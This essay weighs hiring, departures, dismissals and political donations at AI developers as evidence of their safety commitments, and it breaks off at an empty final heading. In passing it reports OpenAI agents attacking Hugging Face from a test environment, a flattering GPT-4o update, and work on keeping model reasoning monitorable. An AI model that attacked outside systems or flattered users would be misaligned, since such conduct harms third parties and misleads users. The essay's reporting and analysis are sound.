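In the summer of 2025 Meta began hiring for a new superintelligence laboratory, and Zuckerberg made many of the offers himself. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, report that Meta's pay packages reached hundreds of millions of dollars and in some cases billions. Keenable's *frontier lab talent flows*, an automatically compiled list of moves reported in the press, lists 14 researchers who moved from OpenAI to Meta, more than on any other route.

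Amodei said that Anthropic wouldn't match these offers, because doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached. According to OODA Loop, he added that employees were staying anyway. He had a strong incentive to say so, but SignalFire's and Zeki's data also show Anthropic losing few people.

Turning down an offer like Meta's is better evidence of commitment than accepting a job at Anthropic, because it may mean giving up a fortune. But those who stayed kept their Anthropic shares. An employee who expected the company to do very well could have refused Meta for purely financial reasons, and that expectation proved correct when Anthropic had its record listing in November 2026.

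OpenAI's employees also held shares in a fast-growing unlisted company, yet a third of those in SignalFire's sample left within two years. If unlisted shares were the only reason people stay, OpenAI should have kept about as many as Anthropic. OpenAI did let employees sell shares in early 2024, which made leaving easier, and its board had just dismissed its chief executive. Some who left that year did so over safety. The comparison still suggests that something other than money helped Anthropic keep its staff.

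Departures from DeepMind are evidence to the contrary. Nearly as many researchers left for Meta as for Anthropic, although Meta promises little beyond personal assistants. Concern for safety could explain the moves to Anthropic but is unlikely to explain those to Meta.

High pay is also better at attracting people than at keeping them. Google and Meta have offered shares that vest quickly, so a recruit can sell them within months and then has less to lose by leaving. Several of Meta's prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Nolan's 2025 article cites a Reuters report of OpenAI retention bonuses above $2 million, and extra shares worth $20 million or more, for researchers who might otherwise have joined Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. A high retention rate may therefore partly reflect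 how much the employer spent to keep people.

### The returns from Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with a team that included about 20 people from OpenAI. The company raised about $2 billion that July. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, all members of the founding team, went back to OpenAI. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure. Andrew Tulloch, another co-founder, had already gone to Meta. Lilian Weng, also a co-founder, left in the summer of 2026, saying the role was affecting her health. Axios cites a report that she then rejoined OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve later AI systems.

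Mission is a poor explanation for people who leave OpenAI and return within about a year, since OpenAI's stated mission had not changed in a way that would bring them back. Other things differed more between the two companies:

- A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise".
- Shares in a startup with one product are riskier than shares in a company that is discussing a listing.
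- Young laboratories may have trouble getting enough chips for research, because suppliers give priority to larger customers.
- Some employees had been frustrated by unclear product plans, although the same researcher thought the company had since resolved this.

All three returning researchers joined the part of OpenAI that makes products, which fits the last explanation. If Keenable's list is right, two of them had left again by the end of August, Zoph for DeepMind and Metz for Meta. Researchers who change employers this often probably don't judge each company's trustworthiness every time, so it would be a mistake to count each move as evidence that the researcher trusts the new employer.

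### The DeepMind exits of June 2026

DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 it lost two of its best-known researchers within 48 hours. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

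Five current and former employees gave Nolan these reasons for the wider run of departures: cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the race, low morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. Safety was not one of the reasons they gave. OpenAI had announced its filing for a listing earlier in June, and that timing fits the last reason. An employee who receives shares before a listing benefits if the price then rises, even if the shares take years to vest.

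Zeki's researchers suggest that DeepMind's tighter publishing rules, which came in as its ratio was falling, were another cause. Those rules and the turn towards products may well have pushed people out, but they don't explain as well why people chose OpenAI and Anthropic, which also keep much of their most valuable research secret. A scientist who mainly wanted freedom might prefer to start a company, as David Silver did after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. Investors valued his startup, Ineffable Intelligence, at $5.1 billion, so he could have freedom without giving up money.

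Adler and Pritzel may have gone to Anthropic largely because Jumper did. If so, their moves add little to what his already suggests about the company.

Vesting dates could help test the financial explanations. Under the usual four-year schedule, about half of an employee's first grant is still unvested at the two-year point where SignalFire's figure stops. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that about 52% of engineers in its wider sample of technology companies stayed four years, but it excluded the AI laboratories because they lacked a long enough record. Many of Anthropic's recruits from 2022 and 2023 are now reaching the four-year mark, just as they become able to sell shares. If most of them stay through 2027, mission will be a much more convincing explanation.

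### One recruit's reasons

Few researchers explain their moves in detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did so when he left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building will destroy humanity's future. He writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world would not allow Anthropic to try to build superintelligence.

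He joined because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. Anthropic needed someone to think about how AI systems with superhuman abilities should behave, which suited his background, and he wanted to see first-hand what he had been writing about. He believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also says he could have taken the job without believing this, because one person can do useful work inside a harmful organisation.

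Carlsmith, a well-known critic of the AI race, says he feels better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors', so his decision to join is evidence in its favour. But he also thinks that Anthropic, like every other developer, lacks an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. Outsiders counting recruits may conclude that he trusts the company, when his choice is evidence only that it compares well with some competitors.

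Money also played some part. When a reader asked why he would accept shares that might bias him, Carlsmith replied that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He mentioned giving some of it away, but also security, freedom and possibly raising children. He planned to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his influence on safety decisions grew. His account deserves more trust because it includes motives that don't flatter him, although he did show the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. He is also not a typical recruit, because he had published his views on AI risk for years, whereas an engineer who joins to work on Claude's servers may not have thought about any of this.

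### Workers who care about the mission

Economists have studied how much less people will accept to work for a purpose they share. In 2005 Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, set out a model in which an employer needs a worker to carry out a project that either succeeds or fails. It works like this:

1. The worker chooses how much effort to make, *e*, which is also the probability of success. Effort costs her *e*²/2.
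2. The employer pays a fixed wage *w* in any case and a bonus *b* if the project succeeds. If she shares the employer's mission, success is worth a further *θ* to her.
3. Her expected payoff is *w* + *e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2. It is highest when *e* = *b* + *θ*, so a dollar's worth of mission makes her work as hard as a dollar of bonus.
4. With that effort, her payoff is *w* + (*b* + *θ*)²/2. She takes the job only if this is at least *u*, the value of her best alternative.

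When good alternatives are available, the employer therefore has to offer:

> *b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − *θ*

The square root is the bonus that a worker with no interest in the mission would demand, and *θ* is the discount that a worker who cares about the mission would give. The discount doesn't grow when rivals raise their offers. Suppose the mission is worth $2 million to a researcher. If a purely commercial colleague would need a $5 million bonus, she would need $3 million, which is 40% less. If higher offers from rivals meant he would need $100 million, she would need $98 million, which is 2% less.

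At 2025 and 2026 pay levels, the model predicts that most mission-minded researchers cost almost as much to hire as anyone else, and that mission decides where they work only when competing offers are close. The exceptions are people who value the mission at tens of millions of dollars. Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody could value it that highly, and refusing Meta's largest offers would be strong evidence of such a conviction. But the model treats every dollar as equally valuable, and a researcher who already has $50 million may hardly notice the next $50 million, which would make refusing easier for her than the sums suggest.

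Besley and Ghatak also assume that employers can see which workers care about the mission. But applicants can pretend to care, and they have more reason to when the pay is high. Anthropic interviews every candidate about its values and says it turns away even excellent people who don't share them, but a clever applicant can learn what to say. Low pay used to screen out some of these applicants, because in 2021 someone who mainly wanted money could have found a safer and better-paid job at Google. Axios reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Amodei has worried about new recruits coming for the money instead of the mission. His worry is reasonable, and joining Anthropic in 2026 is much weaker evidence of commitment than joining it in 2021.

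In the model, the company's mission has some protection because workers who share it make less effort if the employer abandons it, which reduces output. But higher pay elsewhere can change mission-driven organisations even when nobody inside them wants to change, and few industries have become as lucrative as quickly as AI. Besley and Ghatak cite research on American nonprofit hospitals, which tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as competition from managed care spread. They attribute this to the hospitals' need to respond to more profitable commercial employers. *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) presents a later model in which the more productive of two economies is more likely to end up with no intrinsically motivated workers.

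### What employees in other industries knew

Employees may notice misconduct before outsiders do. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, tested this with reviews that employees of more than 4,000 public companies posted on the website Glassdoor from 2008 to 2016. They looked for words, from a vocabulary of over 11,500, that tended to appear before violations reported in the media. According to *Glassdoor reviews as a signal of corporate misconduct*, the method gave at least a year's warning and tracked the misconduct at the bank Wells Fargo between 2009 and 2013. The public did not learn until 2016 that the bank's staff had opened two million fake accounts.

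Employees also seem to know when their company is about to do well. *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (Babenko and Sen, 2016) studied plans through which ordinary employees buy their employer's shares. The quarter of companies whose staff bought most did 10% better on the stock market over the following year than the quarter whose staff bought least. According to NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*, an earlier version of the study started from 1,000 companies, 460 of which had such plans for the whole ten years, and the average employee put in about $1,630 a year. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* found that the rate at which ordinary employees join and leave a company also helps to predict its share price.

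This research supports a commercial explanation for the move to Anthropic. Engineers were already going there in 2023 and 2024, and by the third quarter of 2026 the company had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. The people who moved may have been good at spotting a successful business. A developer can be very profitable and still be careless, so these moves are much weaker evidence of whether it will keep its promises.

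Evidence also suggests that many employees don't know about misconduct at their company until it becomes public. *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that staff rated their employers lower after financial misconduct was revealed, and that the drop was larger among those with shorter tenure. Some may have lowered their ratings because they feared layoffs, but people who already knew about the misconduct would have had less reason to change theirs. Short tenure is normal at AI developers. At a company whose headcount grows by 152% a year, about three in five employees have been there for less than twelve months.

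How much staff can tell us also depends on what they see. Clerks at Wells Fargo knew about the fake accounts because they were opening them. At an AI developer, only a small group may see the results of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, and even they can disagree about how dangerous the model is. The contentment of thousands of colleagues who never see the results is weak evidence about that danger.

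## Resignations and dismissals over safety

Some of the employees who do see such results have resigned or been dismissed, and then publicly explained what happened. Their accounts include details that hiring figures can't, but may be biased by their grievances, concern for their reputations, or shares they hold. OpenAI has had the most cases, beginning in 2024.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led this Superalignment team. The company promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. A chip used for safety research can't train or run a product at the same time, so keeping the promise would leave less computing power for products.

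The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% was based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If that power tripled in a year, the promised amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI didn't publish how it would count the 20%, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team had never received close to the promised 20% of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Nobody has published the figure for how much it received.

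Obsolete's *End of an Era* recounts that Sutskever and Leike resigned that month and that OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted by Fortune (2024)). He joined Anthropic within two weeks. He may have been flattering his next employer, but a researcher who couldn't get chips would also want to move to a company that offered him more.

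In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, told the magazine that nearly half of the staff working on the dangers of AGI were gone. Not all of them left in protest. John Schulman, a co-founder who also went to Anthropic, said a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Few of these people criticised OpenAI in public, and in May 2024 the news site Vox reported one reason. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares that had already vested. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional share sales it arranged, which were then the main way to turn its shares into money.

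Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal is close to an ideal costly signal, because someone who didn't mean his criticism would be unlikely to give up most of his wealth for the right to make it.

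Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents he had signed that contained such terms. He may have signed them without reading them closely, which would mean the chief executive didn't know how OpenAI was keeping former staff quiet.

OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers, told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual. Their ordinary confidentiality duties remained. That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, to let employees raise those concerns anonymously with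 the board, regulators and independent experts, and to accept open criticism. They also asked for protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That request is the hardest for a company to grant, because each employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

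Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called both companies' safety work too weak for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems.

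These charges are broader than Leike's and harder to check, because records can show whether a team received its chips, but deciding what counts as "responsibly" takes judgement. In his job, Coxon would have seen how fast models were improving and how rushed his colleagues were, but not necessarily the results of safety tests or what the board discussed.

By leaving, he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares about ten weeks before the company's record listing, but he kept shares in OpenAI. Those shares might gain if Anthropic does badly, but that is a poor explanation of his posts, because he accused OpenAI of the same thing and called for a slowdown that would probably hurt both companies. The shares do mean that he could leave with less financial worry than a colleague whose savings were all in Anthropic.

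Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track. Curi reports that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns.

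Dario Amodei was more guarded when he told an interviewer that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high", an answer Soares criticised. In September 2025 he had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. He may have become more optimistic or been speaking to a wider audience. He and Hubinger could also have similar numbers in mind, since people can disagree about whether 10% is low or terrifying.

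### When a company agrees with its critic

Hubinger's reply means outsiders don't have to rely on Coxon for his most important claim. Hubinger's team would be among the first to know if Anthropic had a plan for aligning superintelligence, and he had no obvious reason to deny that it had one shortly before a listing. The reply is also evidence that Anthropic's staff feel able to speak frankly.

Anthropic's agreement with a critic is much weaker evidence that it will act differently. Agreeing is easy if the company doesn't have to do anything afterwards, and it can make the company look honest while the criticised conduct continues. Some sceptics go further and think that developers talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt", and an employee who gives up shares and leaves the industry is unlikely to be trying to promote its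 products.

Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which everyone believes in the risk but doesn't believe they can stop alone. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree mainly about whether a person should keep working under those conditions. Hubinger's choice depends on the argument for staying at the frontier, which his frankness doesn't strengthen.

Anthropic's later actions, such as postponing training in November, are a better guide to whether its stated mission can be believed. Coxon may not have influenced that decision, but if the company had changed nothing even though its alignment lead saw no plan, that would have been strong evidence against it.

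### The dismissals of October 1, 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The dismissals became public on October 1. The company described a pattern of misconduct by all three but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

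The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe three quite different situations:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack on Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
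- Balesni was working with other developers on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

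All three deny leaking a story to The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They argue that the story damaged their own work on the subject. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak may have sent METR something that a strict reading of the rules forbade, while believing that his job required it. The question would then be whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly, and answering it would require knowing how the company treats staff outside the safety teams who make similar mistakes. Wang's account is the easiest to test, because her IT requests and her message to the executive should have left dated records.

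Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to OpenAI on September 9 that, according to new reporting and research, the company may have limited the independent audit of the attack. OpenAI might therefore have resented an employee who was close to the auditors, but it might also have had a legitimate reason to control carefully what its staff sent outside. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, sensibly argued that safety researchers shouldn't be free to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information involved matters, and OpenAI hadn't said what kind it was.

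In an earlier, similar case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the company had already given him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board, and that it questioned him about the Superalignment team's loyalty before dismissing him (Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*). Two similar cases look worse than one, but safety researchers talk to outside experts more than most employees do, so they would probably breach even a fair confidentiality policy more often.

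The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. In mid-November, OpenAI instead named METR one of four outside assessors it would embed in the company. The letter's other warning, that colleagues are now afraid to speak, is harder to check because frightened colleagues wouldn't say so publicly. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by giving its findings to the safety committee and letting the committee publish a conclusion.

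### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public a day or two after the dismissals but was a separate matter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events. Robinson explained his reasons for leaving in an essay in The Atlantic.

Robinson was well placed to judge how OpenAI releases its models. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of its current safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and supervised the safety reports for 12 major releases, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He blames the culture more than particular rules. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argues that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger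 as the models become more capable.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants developers to run their laboratories like nuclear plants. The comparison is limited because engineers know roughly how a reactor can fail, whereas developers often discover what a model does wrong only when many people use it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update supports both sides, because the company's tests missed the problem and users found it within days. Learning from mistakes is tolerable when the mistake is flattery, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can break into other companies. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any decision about release.

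OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. But in August it had dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and given the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). It had also disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, five months after its Superalignment team. Spreading safety work across a company can be reasonable, but each closure makes it harder for outsiders to tell who is responsible for the work and how many people are doing it.

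### How to weigh a departure

These cases suggest five things to look at when someone leaves over safety:

- **What the person could see.** Leike knew his own team's computing budget and Robinson knew the release process. Zarkesh, who wrote the open letter about Anthropic, is a good witness to how its staff judge their rivals, but has less authority on whether its alignment methods will work.
- **What leaving cost.** Unvested shares are the usual measure, but the loss has to be compared with what the person already has. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose their shares and how many they have sold. This would help, although wealth has two effects: it makes resigning a weaker signal, and it leaves the person freer to be honest.
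- **Whether a rival gained.** Someone who joins a competitor has a reason to criticise the old employer. Someone who leaves the industry, as Coxon did, has much less of one.
- **Whether others confirm the account.** Documents are best, followed by people whose interests point the other way. Friends can vouch for character but not for facts. Matias (2026), for instance, calls Robinson one of the most principled people he knows.
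- **How many equally informed colleagues stayed.** A single resignation from a team of five means more than one from a team of 500.

| Case | Best-placed to judge | Cost to the person | Gain to a rival | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leike, 2024 | Computing power for his team | Leadership of OpenAI's alignment work | Anthropic hired him | Fortune's sources |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | OpenAI's preparations for AGI | Risked most of his family's wealth | None | Vox's documents, on the exit agreements |
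| Coxon, 2026 | Pace of model training | Unvested shares | None | Hubinger and other colleagues |
| Robinson, 2026 | Safety reports for releases | A senior position | None known | OpenAI's published incidents, in part |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Monitoring and outside audits | Did not choose to leave | None known | None published for either side |

The three researchers' dismissal isn't a costly signal, because they didn't choose it. They did choose to publish the letter, which may make other employers wary of them. But the letter may also restore their reputations, so guilty and innocent employees would both have reason to write one.

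The number of people who stayed is also easy to misread, because an employee may share a critic's worries and think they can do more good inside. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 employees of leading developers who signed a statement saying that the world may need the option to buy time as AI research speeds up, and most of them presumably kept their jobs.

### Silence under contract and fear

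Suppose 50 people at a developer know about its safety practices. If something is seriously wrong, each has a 5% chance of publicly criticising the developer during the year. If not, the chance is 1%, because some people will object to almost anything. Now suppose a contract or fear silences nine out of ten of the people who would have spoken, reducing the chances to 0.5% and 0.1%. The table shows how confident an observer who starts at even odds should then be that something is wrong. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes people decide independently.

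| Public critics among 50 informed staff | If staff are free to speak | If nine in ten stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11% | 45% |
| One | 40% | 80% |
| Three | 95% | 99% |

If 50 informed employees are free to speak and none criticizes the developer, their silence is very reassuring. Even one critic is fewer than we would expect if something were badly wrong. But if a contract bars most of them from speaking, we learn almost nothing from a lack of critics. A single critic is also much stronger evidence of a problem, because we can assume that others with concerns stayed silent.

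OpenAI's old agreements were especially misleading because they forbade people to mention that the agreements existed. An outsider in 2023 would have used the first column of results, although the second was closer to the truth, and been falsely reassured. The same problem could return without any contract. If Korbak and colleagues are right that their dismissal frightened people, fewer people will probably criticize OpenAI, whether or not its safety practices improve.

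Employees have other reasons to stay quiet, such as friendship, unvested shares and real trade secrets, so their silence is weak evidence at every developer. A developer that wants outsiders to take its staff's silence as a good sign could publish its exit agreements and confidentiality rules.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. The Right to Warn letter objected that many of the risks its signatories worried about weren't regulated, so an employee could report a serious danger and have no protection. Lawmakers have since extended protection to some of these reports.

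California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Under the act, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous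 internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes outside contractors and pretraining researchers such as Coxon. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, evaluators or other developers, so it wouldn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's work with rival companies, even if everything in their letter is true. An older California law protects employees more generally, but only when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal.

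The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects staff, contractors, former employees and job applicants, and lets them report directly to the authorities. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for such reports in November 2025. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The report has to concern a breach, but gross neglect of safety could count as one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A researcher dismissed from a job in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use European law to get it back.

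US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of the House introduced a companion bill. Neither has become law. The bills would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer has broken no law. An employee could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to federal court, which could order the company to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages. She couldn't sign these rights away, so a developer couldn't use an exit agreement like OpenAI's to stop her from reporting a danger to the government.

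## Lobbying, political money and staff pressure

Grassley's whistleblower bill has been pending in Congress since May 2025. What developers tell lawmakers and which campaigns their executives fund partly determine whether bills like it pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want binding rules for the most powerful models. But in the 2026 elections, OpenAI's president helped fund a group that attacked the co-author of such rules, while Anthropic and its staff funded groups on the other side.

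### Brockman and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), it campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres. The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

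Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave the network $25 million in 2025. According to the group, they promised another $25 million for early 2026, but *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the second payment never came. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public did not learn of this until the New York Times reported it on September 30.

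Employees had been objecting for some time, and at a meeting in May they pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, about the company's links to the group, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). On June 1, in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), the company said that it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and that no outside group speaks for it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff that day, according to internal messages obtained for *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Brockman's own message followed ten days later.

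This sequence suggests that employees changed his mind, but he may already have had doubts, because the payment was overdue before they confronted Lehane. He called the group a distraction rather than a mistake. His withdrawal didn't cripple it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network still had $34 million in cash in October.

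Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that sets safety and reporting requirements for the largest developers. Bores ran for Congress and narrowly lost his primary in June. Fearn puts the group's spending against him at about $8.2 million and the spending of pro-regulation groups in his favour at more than $19 million. With more than twice as much outside money behind him as against him, it is hard to blame the industry's money for his defeat. The industry's spending could still have discouraged other lawmakers from writing AI bills.

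OpenAI's June post also criticised political groups that hide whom they represent. The Intercept later found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. OpenAI says it has no control over the group or knowledge of its operations. But OpenAI's president has given the group money, and a lawmaker it attacks may not care much whether the money came from the president or the company.

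### Anthropic's spending

Hadas Gold reported for CNN that Anthropic gave $20 million early in 2026 to a group that campaigns for more AI regulation. Lehane told her that OpenAI wouldn't make similar gifts because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. In April Anthropic announced its own political committee, AnthroPAC. A reader of Transformer objected that an article contrasting AnthroPAC with OpenAI's lack of a committee left out the much larger sums Brockman gave.

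Anthropic's gift at least matches what it says in public, but it is small for the company, at little more than 0.1% of its revenue for the third quarter of 2026. It may hurt Anthropic more politically, since the Trump administration was already hostile to the company. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, describes a new campaign by Trump's allies against Anthropic and safety advocates. However, a law that forced rivals to match Anthropic's precautions would remove a commercial disadvantage, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same gift.

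### What the employees gave

The most detailed look at staff donations is Pho and Waldron's (2026) *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, published by Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It examines federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The totals for Anthropic and OpenAI staff are sums of the gifts the article lists.

| Company | Executives' gifts | Employees' gifts | How concentrated |
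| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First, which backs candidates who favour AI guardrails | About $3.4 million, including $2.2 million to Public First and $254,000 to Bores | Six people gave nearly nine-tenths |
| OpenAI | The Brockmans: $50 million to Leading the Future and the pro-Trump MAGA Inc.; Altman: $7,000 to a senator | About $600,000, including $205,000 to Guardrails Alliance and $86,000 to Bores | One person gave two-thirds |
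| Google DeepMind | None listed | At least $320,000, including $250,000 to Public First | One person gave 78% |

Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that tech workers set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Its largest donor from OpenAI, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave it $200,000 and gave the same amount to another group supporting Bores. He told Wired that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. Although AI researchers are well paid, giving $400,000 to oppose his own company's president is credible evidence of his beliefs.

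It is much weaker evidence of what his colleagues believe. Mission Local found 16 OpenAI employees and 45 Anthropic employees who gave to Bores directly, a small share of each company's staff. People content with the current rules have little reason to donate, so the filings over-represent those who want change. Federal filings also miss gifts to state candidates and to nonprofits that keep their donors secret. For example, Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees while the state was considering AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

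The smaller gifts may have mattered more than their size suggests. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* says that candidates can spend direct donations as they like, unlike a super PAC's money. According to the article, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average was over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors.

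### OpenAI's late endorsements

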